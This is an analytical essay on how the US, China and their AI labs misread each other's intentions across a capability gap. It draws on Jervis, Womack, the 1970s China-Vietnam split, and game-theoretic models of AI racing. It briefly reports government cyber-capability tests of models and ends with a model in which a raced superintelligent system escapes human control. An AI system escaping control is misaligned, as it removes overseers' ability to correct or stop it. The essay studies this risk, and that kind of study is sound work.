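# How states and AI labs with unequal AI capability read each other's intentions

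## Who is reading whom, and how unequal are they?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing national security. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to a policy of "technological containment".

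Governments and AI companies have to judge what their rivals intend from thin evidence, such as test scores, chip shipments, speeches, policy documents and product launches. They also differ in capability. The *capability gap* between two actors is the difference between what their AI systems can do, including systems they have not released to the public. The follower has to judge what the leader will do with its advantage, while the leader has to judge what the follower would do if it caught up, and whether it is closer than it looks. Governments faced the same problem with battleships and missiles, but AI capability is harder to measure. For that reason, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect rivals to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and warn that two sides might go to war with each believing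 it had a good chance of winning.

### The parties

Most attention goes to the United States, the leading state, and China, which is second. The companies that build the models, known as labs, watch each other just as closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the strongest in China. The most contentious issue between the two groups is *distillation*, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat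 as models may fall behind*.

A government also has to read the labs on its own soil. The lab knows its models better, but the government holds the legal power. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. An official in that debate must judge whether a lab that warns about its own product is being candid, while the lab must guess how much control the official wants.

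Other states depend on models built elsewhere. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), former US cyber diplomat R. David Edelman said Europeans at the Munich Security Conference feared that Washington might one day cut their companies off from American models. They were also wary of relying on Chinese technology. These states are trying to read a supplier's intentions, and they have few ways to respond if they misread them.

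### How large the gap is in late 2026

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. The best Chinese models took seven months on average to match the scores of the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months.

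Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 vary widely. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with current American ones. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding and came third in a broad ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. By mid-September, The Korea Times reported, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth.

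The autumn figures conflict just as badly. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on one benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. New American models and the choice of test each explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis had recently revised its method, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on the added parts.

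Estimates in months are steadier. The strongest *open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run, are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a fair proxy for China's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at four months on average for the first part of 2026. Together with CAISI's estimate of eight months, this suggests a gap in general ability of four to eight months, probably towards the upper end since Fable 5.2 came out. The nine months that Tom's Hardware mentions is a projection of how large the gap could become if chip controls and defences against distillation work. All these figures compare released models, so estimating the true gap also requires guessing how capable each side's unreleased models are.

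The gap in computing power is far wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes the chips China makes itself. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, when Google alone held about a quarter. That count leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, neither of which is trivial. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

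Which country leads in deployment, meaning how widely people and firms use AI, depends on the measure. The United States is far ahead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. China may lead in using AI in the physical economy, and Brookings credits it with the lead in physical AI. Kyle Chan, another of the Brookings speakers, described a Chinese policy of working AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services, while American labs pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. Low prices also help Chinese models spread. Edelman said that some American companies run them despite misgivings because they cost 5% of the American equivalent.

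Military use is the hardest of the four to compare because most of the public information is doctrine and declared goals. Qi Haotian, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, reports that both armed forces already use AI widely in weapons and support systems and are exploring its use in command. Neither has published anything that would let an outsider rank them. The closest thing to a measurement is testing of hacking, a skill that armed forces want. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave models a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while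 the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The simulated network had no defenders, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a real operation.

Measured in time, open-weight models have a modest lag behind the frontier in cyber capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months.

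A party can therefore lead on one measure and trail badly on another, and rivals tend to focus on the measure that worries them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Americans often cite this as a reason China will win. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of that power and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. The argument is sound for the next year or two of frontier models, but it is less useful for predicting who will get more economic or military use out of models that are merely good enough.

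### The vocabulary of signalling

A few terms from the study of conflict recur in this subject.

- A *signal* is an act or statement from which another party infers capability or intention. The release of Kimi K3 was one: Americans drew conclusions from it about how good Chinese labs had become.
- *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. China says that it seeks no AI arms race, and a government bent on one could say so just as easily.
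- A *costly signal* informs because a sender with other intentions would find it too expensive to send. A state that opened its largest data centres to foreign inspectors would lose little if it had no secret weapons project there, and a great deal if it had. (Costly signals come in several kinds.)
- A party's *type* is its hidden preferences. Two governments with identical chips and models are of different types if one would use a lead to coerce its neighbours and the other would not.
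- A *misperception* is a belief about a rival's capability or intention that differs from the truth. Anyone who concluded from the July headlines that China had drawn level in hacking held one.
- A *security dilemma* is a situation in which steps one party takes for its own safety make another less safe. AI that tracks submarines protects the coast of the state that owns it, and it also threatens the missiles a rival keeps at sea to deter attack.
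- A *spiral* is a sequence in which each party's defensive response confirms the other's fear. Washington restricts chips out of fear of Chinese military AI, Beijing builds its own chip industry for fear of being cut off, and Washington takes the new industry as proof that it was right to worry.

### Three judgements that people run together

Reading a rival involves judging what it can do, what it wants now, and what it will want once it is stronger. Each judgement needs different evidence, and settling one does not settle the others.

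Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Tests of capability can at least narrow down the size of that lead. But even the most precise benchmark can't establish whether Chinese labs would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed, which depends on their present intentions. The reason to mind being overtaken is a belief about what the Chinese government would do if it were ahead, and benchmarks can't test that either.

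People confuse intentions with capabilities in both directions. Qian complains that Americans take Beijing's policy documents, which record ambitions, as evidence of what China has already achieved. It is at least as common to assume that a rival intends to do something harmful because it could.

The last of the three judgements is the hardest because the evidence for it does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Chan's account of Chinese priorities suggests the same. Both claims are about present aims, so a reader could accept them and still fear a China with a large lead. Chinese readers can reason the same way about the United States. Leaders change, and ambitions change when more becomes achievable. Even a sincere government has trouble making a credible promise not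 to use power it will have later, which theorists call the *commitment problem*.

### Two models of hostility

There are two standard explanations for a rival's threatening behaviour, which the political scientist Robert Jervis compared in the 1970s. In the *spiral model*, hostility comes from mutual fear. Neither side wants to attack, but each arms against the other and mistakes the other's arming for aggression. Threats make this worse, and the remedy is *reassurance*, which means signalling meant to convince the other side that you will not harm it. In the *deterrence model*, hostility comes from aggressive aims. The rival is probing for weakness, so concessions invite more demands, and the remedy is to stand firm.

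Each remedy does harm if the other model is true, so the right policy depends on which model fits and how much damage each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has aggressive aims, *E* the damage if one reassures such a rival and it exploits the opening, and *S* the damage if one stands firm against a rival that was only afraid. The expected damage is *pE* from reassurance and (1 − *p*)*S* from firmness, so firmness is better when *p* is greater than *S*/(*E* + *S*). Someone who thinks exploitation is four times as bad as a needless spiral should stand firm once *p* passes one in five. Someone who fears that a spiral could end in nuclear war may want *p* above nine in ten before standing firm. Two analysts who agree on how likely China is to have aggressive aims can therefore still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

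People disagree about chip controls along these lines. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest from a Washington think tank, treats advanced Chinese AI as a growing threat and calls for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race. China's behaviour so far does not show which side is right, because a frightened state and an aggressive one would do many of the same things. Chan told Brookings that the controls slow Chinese labs but also push Beijing towards building its own chip industry. The spiral model predicts that response, but so does the deterrence model, in which an ambitious China would want its own chip industry anyway.

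A rival can be both afraid and ambitious. Qi argues in the volume by Xiao and colleagues that the military AI contest is worse than a plain security dilemma, because each country wants not only to keep what it has but also to use the technology to shift matters in its favour. If Qi is right, a policy that assumes only one motive will overlook the other. The CNAS writers seem to allow for this. Alongside the case for tighter controls, two of them urge President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI, both to signal strength and to agree on measures against accidents.

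## Why do stronger and weaker parties misread each other?

Choosing between the spiral and deterrence models requires judging a rival's motives, and governments tend to make similar mistakes when they do this. Jervis described about a dozen of these errors in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and developed them at length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Any government, strong or weak, can make them. A later theory by the political scientist Brantly Womack explains why the two sides of an unequal relationship make different mistakes.

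### Errors that any government can make

The most basic error is fitting new evidence to old beliefs. Jervis expected this to be worst when the evidence is ambiguous and the observer is confident. In one of the experiments behind the idea, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed. People found these cards harder to recognise than normal ones, and some people at first mistook them for normal cards. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, probably because their training had taught them to expect it.

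For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most of Europe's leaders thought the German chancellor Bismarck had aggressive plans, when his main goal was to keep things as they were. They remembered how he had prepared for war, and his manoeuvres to preserve peace looked much the same.

Jervis did not conclude that people who reason this way are irrational, because nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory, and a rival may be trying to deceive. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. So an American official who is biased about China, or a Chinese official who is biased about America, may still be right.

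Another common error is to see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own side's actions, but they see only what the other side does, so they look for a plan that would explain it. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's provocations were official policy.

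Observers also tend to attribute ambiguous behaviour to the actor's fixed character. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reports that American observers do this more than East Asian ones, who consider a wider range of causes.

Governments that aren't hiding their peaceful aims also tend to assume that others can see them. When a rival then arms itself, they attribute this to the rival's ambitions and overlook their own part in it. But when a rival does something welcome, they are quick to take the credit. As a result, they learn little about how threatening they look.

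Jervis thought that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are. He added that correcting for this might not serve their interests if missing a real threat would harm them far more than a needless spiral of hostility. In *War and Misperception*, he notes that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war, and that states can go to war even when they see each other accurately.

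### Womack's theory of asymmetric relations

Womack's *China and Vietnam* explains why the weaker party might err differently from the stronger, which Jervis's biases do not. It treats an unequal relationship as two relationships, the strong state's to the weak one and the weak state's to the strong one. These differ because the weaker state is more exposed, so a dispute that is minor for Beijing can decide Vietnam's future.

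The weaker side therefore watches closely and makes what Womack calls errors of overattention. It notices everything the stronger side does and assumes that all of it matters. *Asymmetry and International Relationships* (Womack, 2015) gives an example from Hanoi during the hostility of the 1980s. Young Vietnamese researchers said that Chinese border authorities were forcing the pregnant Vietnamese wives of Chinese farmers back across the border, and took this for a scheme to infiltrate Vietnam with Chinese offspring. Womack thought it more likely that villages were trying to meet China's strict birth quotas, and that foreign wives were the easiest people to remove. The researchers had not considered this. They knew the facts better than Womack did, but they connected unrelated actions.

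The stronger side makes mistakes because it pays too little attention. It has less to gain or lose, so it acts without working out how its actions will look to the weaker side, and it is slow to correct its mistakes. Womack's *The United States and Sino-Vietnamese Relations* (2008) attributes the failure of the 1978 talks on restoring American ties with Vietnam largely to indifference and lingering hostility in Washington. The United States did not recognise Vietnam until 1995, after more than 160 other countries had.

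These errors cause friction in quiet times, but in a crisis each side's misreading makes the other's worse. The stronger side finally pays attention because it wants the problem to go away, and it tries to bully the weaker side into line. According to Womack's *Sustainable International Leadership* (2010), the weaker state is likely to take this for a general attack and respond with desperate measures. The stronger side sees an overreaction to limited pressure and pushes harder.

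Womack thinks each side's view has a basis in fact. Vietnam is not China's equal, and China is threatening to Vietnam whether or not it means to be. The difference in outlook comes from the two countries' positions, so more information would not remove it.

Under the theory, unequal relationships can still be stable for centuries if each side gives the other what it most needs. The weaker side needs credible recognition of its autonomy, and the stronger side needs deference, meaning acceptance of its greater power. The weaker side can defer in this sense without obeying, and the two can bargain hard over particular interests. They can also set aside disputes they cannot settle, and use state visits and other diplomatic ritual to reduce suspicion. Belonging to a wider regional group also gives the weaker side some protection.

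### China and Vietnam in the 1970s

Womack's main modern case is the collapse of the alliance between China and Vietnam. China had been North Vietnam's chief supporter against France, the Saigon government and the United States. The two drifted apart from the mid-1960s, as China quarrelled with the Soviet Union and went through the Cultural Revolution, but Vietnam depended on Chinese aid and kept its complaints to itself. After outlasting the United States and winning the war in 1975, Vietnam stopped holding back its complaints and deferring to China.

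In Womack's account, China pays Vietnam little attention unless Vietnam appears to be tied to some global force, as it appeared to be tied to the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. Vietnam, by contrast, paid too much attention to China. *The Sino-Vietnamese Dispute over Territorial Claims, 1974–1978* (Path, 2011) uses internal Vietnamese government papers to trace how Vietnamese leaders mobilised the country against what they saw as a threat of Chinese territorial expansion. Their nationalist campaign encouraged the mistreatment of Chinese residents and experts in northern Vietnam, and the resulting fear led many Chinese to flee in 1977 and 1978.

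In May 1978 China cancelled industrial projects it had promised to build in Vietnam. In June Vietnam joined Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, and in November it signed a friendship treaty with Moscow. On 25 December it invaded Cambodia, whose Khmer Rouge government China supported. China attacked Vietnam on 17 February 1979 and withdrew about a month later. Hostility lasted until 1991, when the two governments restored normal relations, although neither had won or apologised.

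The sequence fits the theory well. Vietnam looked for a protector against a neighbour it feared, and its choice of protector made it look like a Soviet proxy. Womack points out that a weak state also takes a risk when it allies with a distant great power against a nearer one, because the distant power may change its policy for reasons unrelated to its ally. Moscow did so in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev adopted a new policy for the Pacific.

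But other explanations also fit. *The Soviet Union in the Sino-Vietnamese strategic triangle (1975–1979)* (Luu and Vu, 2026) treats the Soviet Union as central, in which case an account of two unequal neighbours would leave out a main cause. The political scientist Tyler Jost, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, blames leaders who cut themselves off from their own sources of information. Jost's examples include Deng Xiaoping's decision to attack Vietnam in 1979 and Lyndon Johnson's errors over Vietnam in the 1960s. Both men led the stronger side, as Womack would expect, but Jost traces their mistakes to succession pressures and the workings of their bureaucracies. An isolated leader of a weak state could make the same kind of mistake.

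The case is also difficult because Vietnam's fear of Chinese aggression was accurate by 1979, when China attacked, even if Vietnam's own conduct had helped to bring the attack about. Its fear of losing territory permanently looks exaggerated, since China withdrew, although Vietnamese resistance may be part of the reason.

### Does power make people worse at seeing other viewpoints?

Womack argues that the stronger side is careless because it has so little at stake. Some psychologists have suggested that power itself makes people worse at imagining what others see.

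In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of the first group drew it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. About one in eight of the second group did the same.

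The experiment became famous, but it had fewer than 60 participants. In 2016, the replication project Many Labs 3 repeated one experiment from the same paper with more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. Recalling a moment of power for a few minutes is also very different from running a ministry or a leading lab. The evidence that power itself makes people worse at seeing others' perspectives is weak, but Womack's theory does not depend on it. A foreign ministry can neglect a small country because its best people are working on something else.

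Trying harder to see the rival's point of view may not help officials either. Abbe finds that perspective-taking sometimes helps negotiators but can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel threatened. An official who expects hostility may imagine a hostile plan in convincing detail and become more certain of it. Abbe recommends seeking information that could prove one's assumptions wrong, but this is slower and requires people who know the rival's language. Few Americans speak Chinese, and travel between the United States and China has fallen since 2020.

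Abbe finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although the gap may be closing. Research on culture would suggest that Chinese observers read other people's motives more flexibly than Americans do, whereas Womack's theory predicts greater suspicion on the weaker side. The finding therefore suggests that relative strength matters as well as culture, but only tentatively, because Chinese observers may also have better reasons for suspicion.

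### What AI adds

All of these errors are more likely when evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about AI often is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of what it can do are often very inaccurate. People therefore rely more on what they already believe. When test scores conflict as badly as they did in the autumn of 2026, people who expect China to catch up and people who expect the American lead to last can each find a figure that supports their view. States are also less certain of their own strength than before. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

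Unreleased models make misreading worse because outsiders cannot test them. The follower has to guess how much the leader is holding back, and it will tend to guess high if it has much to fear. The leader is also unsure what the follower is holding back, but it may assume the follower's latest release is the best it can do, then be alarmed by the next one. The American reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 looked somewhat like this.

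Unlike a missile silo, AI also has both civilian and military uses. A model that writes software well can also help find flaws in an enemy's software, and the same data centre can serve an online shop or an air force. An observer who sees the chips arrive therefore learns little about their purpose. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a state with a small nuclear force relies on to survive a first strike. Others think that countermeasures would keep them hidden. A government that shares the fear has reason to see danger in AI progress that the company responsible regards as purely commercial.

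The last source of confusion is the relationship between companies and states. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Xiao's 2025 research, quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), found that Chinese military researchers interpreting AlphaGo consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and viewed what private firms could do "as an extension of state capabilities".

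The Chinese researchers seem to have made the error Jervis described by taking a company's project for part of a national plan. Google showed its independence from the Pentagon in 2018, when it decided after employee protests not to renew a contract to help analyse drone footage. But the researchers were partly right, because governments can buy what companies build. Patell and Guest note that the US military has since awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The researchers' reading exaggerated the connection in 2017 but was closer to the truth by 2025. The evidence also concerns military researchers, who had professional reasons to look for military meaning, and it does not establish what China's leaders believed.

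### How well does the account hold up?

The biases Jervis describes would lead both sides to overestimate how hostile and how planned the other's actions are. Womack's theory is more specific because it predicts which side will make which mistake.

| | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error | Fails to notice how threatening its actions look | Finds a plan behind unconnected actions |
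| Error in a crisis | Expects limited pressure to produce compliance | Takes limited pressure for a general attack |
| What would count against the theory | It foresees the weaker side's reactions as well as the weaker side foresees its own | It sees no more coordination in its rival's actions than the stronger side does |

The AlphaGo case fits the right-hand column. The Chinese complaint of "technological containment" also appears to fit, but it may not be a misperception. Some Americans who support chip controls say openly that they want to extend the American lead. If their view is driving policy, the Chinese reading is at least partly correct, and it is wrong to classify it as an error. Counting misperceptions requires independent evidence of what the other side intended, and for current AI policy most of that evidence is secret.

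The theory fits the stronger side less well. Womack expects that side to be inattentive, but American officials, think tanks and journalists follow Chinese AI closely. The American lead of four to eight months is also much smaller than the gap between China and Vietnam, and the United States fears being overtaken, which China never had to fear from Vietnam. Americans therefore have a great deal at stake and can be expected to make some of the weaker side's errors too, such as reading every Chinese model release as a move by Beijing.

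Womack's partial answer is that more attention does not automatically bring more understanding. A great power tends to look at other countries with one question in mind and lose patience with anything that does not answer it. In the 1950s and 1960s, Vietnam mattered enormously to Washington, but only as a front in the Cold War. Americans who ask only whether China is winning the race to AGI may similarly miss the Chinese government's interest in using AI in factories and hospitals. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any error by the stronger side can be attributed to either too little attention or the wrong kind.

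A better test would examine a government that is weak in one relationship and strong in another. Vietnam was weaker than China in the 1970s but much stronger than Cambodia, and Womack argues that asymmetry also shaped its misunderstandings with the Khmer Rouge. On this theory, Vietnam's leaders would have been too suspicious of China and too careless about Cambodia. In AI, China is behind the United States and far ahead of most of its neighbours. If Chinese officials read American companies as a single coordinated force but are surprised when South-East Asian governments distrust Chinese models, that would support the theory. If they are equally suspicious of the United States and their neighbours, Chinese politics is a more likely cause than relative strength. European worries about losing access to American models offer another possible test, since the gap there is large and US officials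 are preoccupied with other issues.

Forecasts would give clearer evidence than case studies. Researchers could ask Chinese and American analysts for dated predictions of the other country's next moves on chips, model releases and military contracts, and later compare their mistakes. Womack's theory implies that Chinese analysts would overestimate how coordinated American moves are, and that American analysts would too often fail to predict Chinese reactions to American actions. If both groups made the same kinds of mistakes, that would suggest the cause is the general biases Jervis describes rather than the capability gap.

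## Can a weaker party's fear bring on the hostility it expects?

Vietnam's leaders feared China in the 1970s and turned to the Soviet Union for protection. China then attacked Vietnam, partly because it had sided with the Soviets. Scholars have argued since the 1950s that fearing a danger can help bring it on, even when both sides would rather live in peace. They can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to make the argument precise enough to show when it holds.

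### From fear to provocation

A weaker party that fears attack or domination can't be sure the danger is real, so it takes precautions. It may hide how capable its systems are, spy on the leader, copy the leader's models, stockpile chips or start a crash programme to catch up. The stronger party notices some of this. If it thinks everyone knows it is peaceful, it is likely to conclude that the weaker party is planning something hostile. It then responds with restrictions, threats or a faster programme of its own, which the weaker party takes as proof that it was right to be afraid.

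*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of how a stronger party can misread a weaker party's fear. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate hearing that the treaty creating NATO was aimed only at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally agreed that only burglars need fear a law against burglary. On this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would count as evidence of guilt rather than fear.

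A weaker party can increase the hostility it fears by acting tough to hide its weakness. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) describes Stalin doing this after 1945. Stalin knew how weak the Soviet Union was and thought that any sign of uncertainty would invite American and British pressure, so he chose a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". This policy was likely to make the West more afraid and more hostile.

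John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament a year later. The economist Thomas Schelling added the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might be about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. An attack made for this reason is *pre-emptive*. Jervis then worked out what makes the dilemma severe or mild. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

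### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or to show restraint. The table shows the value of each combination of choices to one of the states.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, so neither is aggressive. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival shows restraint at 3, racing while its rival also races at 2, and showing restraint while its rival races at 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival will show restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that prefers mutual restraint should therefore still race if it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will.

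Now suppose that one state is weaker and has more to lose. If it holds back while its rival races, it may lose its independence, which makes that outcome worth −4 to it instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 8*p* − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

Say the weaker side is 80% confident that the stronger side will hold back. It expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it races. If the stronger side can work this out, it races too, because restraint would then bring it 0 and racing 2. The weaker side sees its rival racing, as it feared, and each side ends up with 2 when both could have had 4 by holding back.

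This can happen even if the stronger side doesn't doubt the weaker side's good will. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a general version in which each player is either a normal type that prefers mutual restraint or a bad type that always races. It shows that if one player distrusts the other too much, both race, even when everyone knows that the distrustful player is a normal type. The stronger side also doesn't have to be certain that the weaker side is afraid. In the example, it races if it sees more than a one in three chance that the weaker side is too frightened to hold back.

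In their formula, mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual racing 0, *g* is the value of racing against a restrained rival, and *l* is the loss from showing restraint while the rival races. A player can show restraint as long as the probability that its rival is a bad type is no more than (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). In the example, *g* is 1/2 for both sides, but *l* is 1 for the stronger side and 3 for the weaker, so the threshold is 1/3 for the stronger side and 1/7 for the weaker.

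Jervis thinks that *l*, the loss from being exploited, drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor whose aims had become clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would not have that time, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are. American officials who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

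A stronger party may therefore gain by making its rival safer. If the weaker side's payoff from showing restraint alone were −1 instead of −4, its threshold would fall to 3/4, and it would hold back if it were 80% confident. Some American analysts used this reasoning around 1960 to argue that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. But a safer rival is also harder to coerce and may take advantage of its safety to commit hostile acts.

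The numbers in the example are invented, but governments sometimes rank outcomes like this. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

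### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In the example the two sides choose at the same time. If the weaker side instead moves first and the stronger side matches whatever it sees, racing brings the weaker side only 2, because its rival will race back. Restraint brings 4 if the stronger side is normal and −4 if it is not. With 80% confidence that the stronger side is normal, restraint averages 2.4, so the same frightened state now holds back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that taking turns makes peace easier as long as misreadings are rare enough.

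That condition is hard to meet, because this weaker side goes back to racing if the chance that the stronger side will mistake restraint for racing is more than one in 16. In AI, the chance of such a mistake seems likely to be that high, because outsiders can't see what a lab is training or what it has decided not to train.

Repeated dealings help if each side knows when the other has misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that two normal players then eventually recognise each other as normal and settle into peace. If a player doesn't know that its rival has misread it, the rival's retaliation looks unprovoked, and conflict can become permanent. Secret AI programmes are closer to the second case.

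Kydd was more optimistic, concluding that spirals between two sides that only want security probably make up a small share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. If he is right, a party that fears its rival is usually right to, because harmless rivals tend to recognize each other as harmless and most of the remaining conflicts involve a party with hostile aims. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that in repeated games, conflict between sides that only want security can stay common even when any single misreading is very unlikely. But the players in their model care only about the current round, so they never take a risk to build trust for later. Real governments sometimes do, which makes Kydd's conclusion more plausible than the reply suggests.

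The effect of a visible act of restraint also depends on what the audience thinks trust is for. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing may find cooperating under deep distrust riskier than not cooperating. Each side also judges any proposal first by whether it helps the other.

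### When the fear is accurate

Suppose the stronger side values racing against a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3. Dominance is now worth more to it than mutual restraint, perhaps because it could dictate terms of trade or settle a territorial dispute by force. It does better by racing whatever the weaker side does. This is the bad type, which the weaker side thought it had a 20% chance of facing. The weaker side was right to race, and would have been 6 points worse off if someone had talked it into restraint.

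An outside observer would again see the weaker side hedge, the stronger side race, and each blame the other. People who know about the security dilemma are more likely to assume that the weaker side's fear was mistaken. Jervis notes that many British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because they believed needless hostility had helped cause the First World War.

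Ambition can also add to fear. If the stronger side values exploiting a restrained rival at 3.5, it still prefers mutual restraint, but it must be 80% confident, instead of 67%, that the rival will hold back before it does the same. This may best describe the military contest between China and the United States, in which Qi Haotian sees both ambition and fear. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes how each side takes the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up. A small desire for advantage on each side would make both much harder to reassure.

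### When both sides fear losing control of AI

The only danger in racing considered so far comes from the rival. A race to superintelligence might also produce a system that nobody can control, which would harm the winner as well as the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether this risk could make a moratorium serve each state's own interest.

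The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. If the winner raced, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of experts; if it paused, the chance is zero. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be greater than 1 because extinction would do more harm than any victory could do good. Racing also makes a state more likely to beat a rival that pauses.

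If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × *k* × *q* − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much racing improves the odds. A frontrunner has a low *q*, so even a modest fear of losing control will persuade it to pause. A laggard has a high *q* and needs a much stronger fear. If the rival is racing, the thresholds for both are higher.

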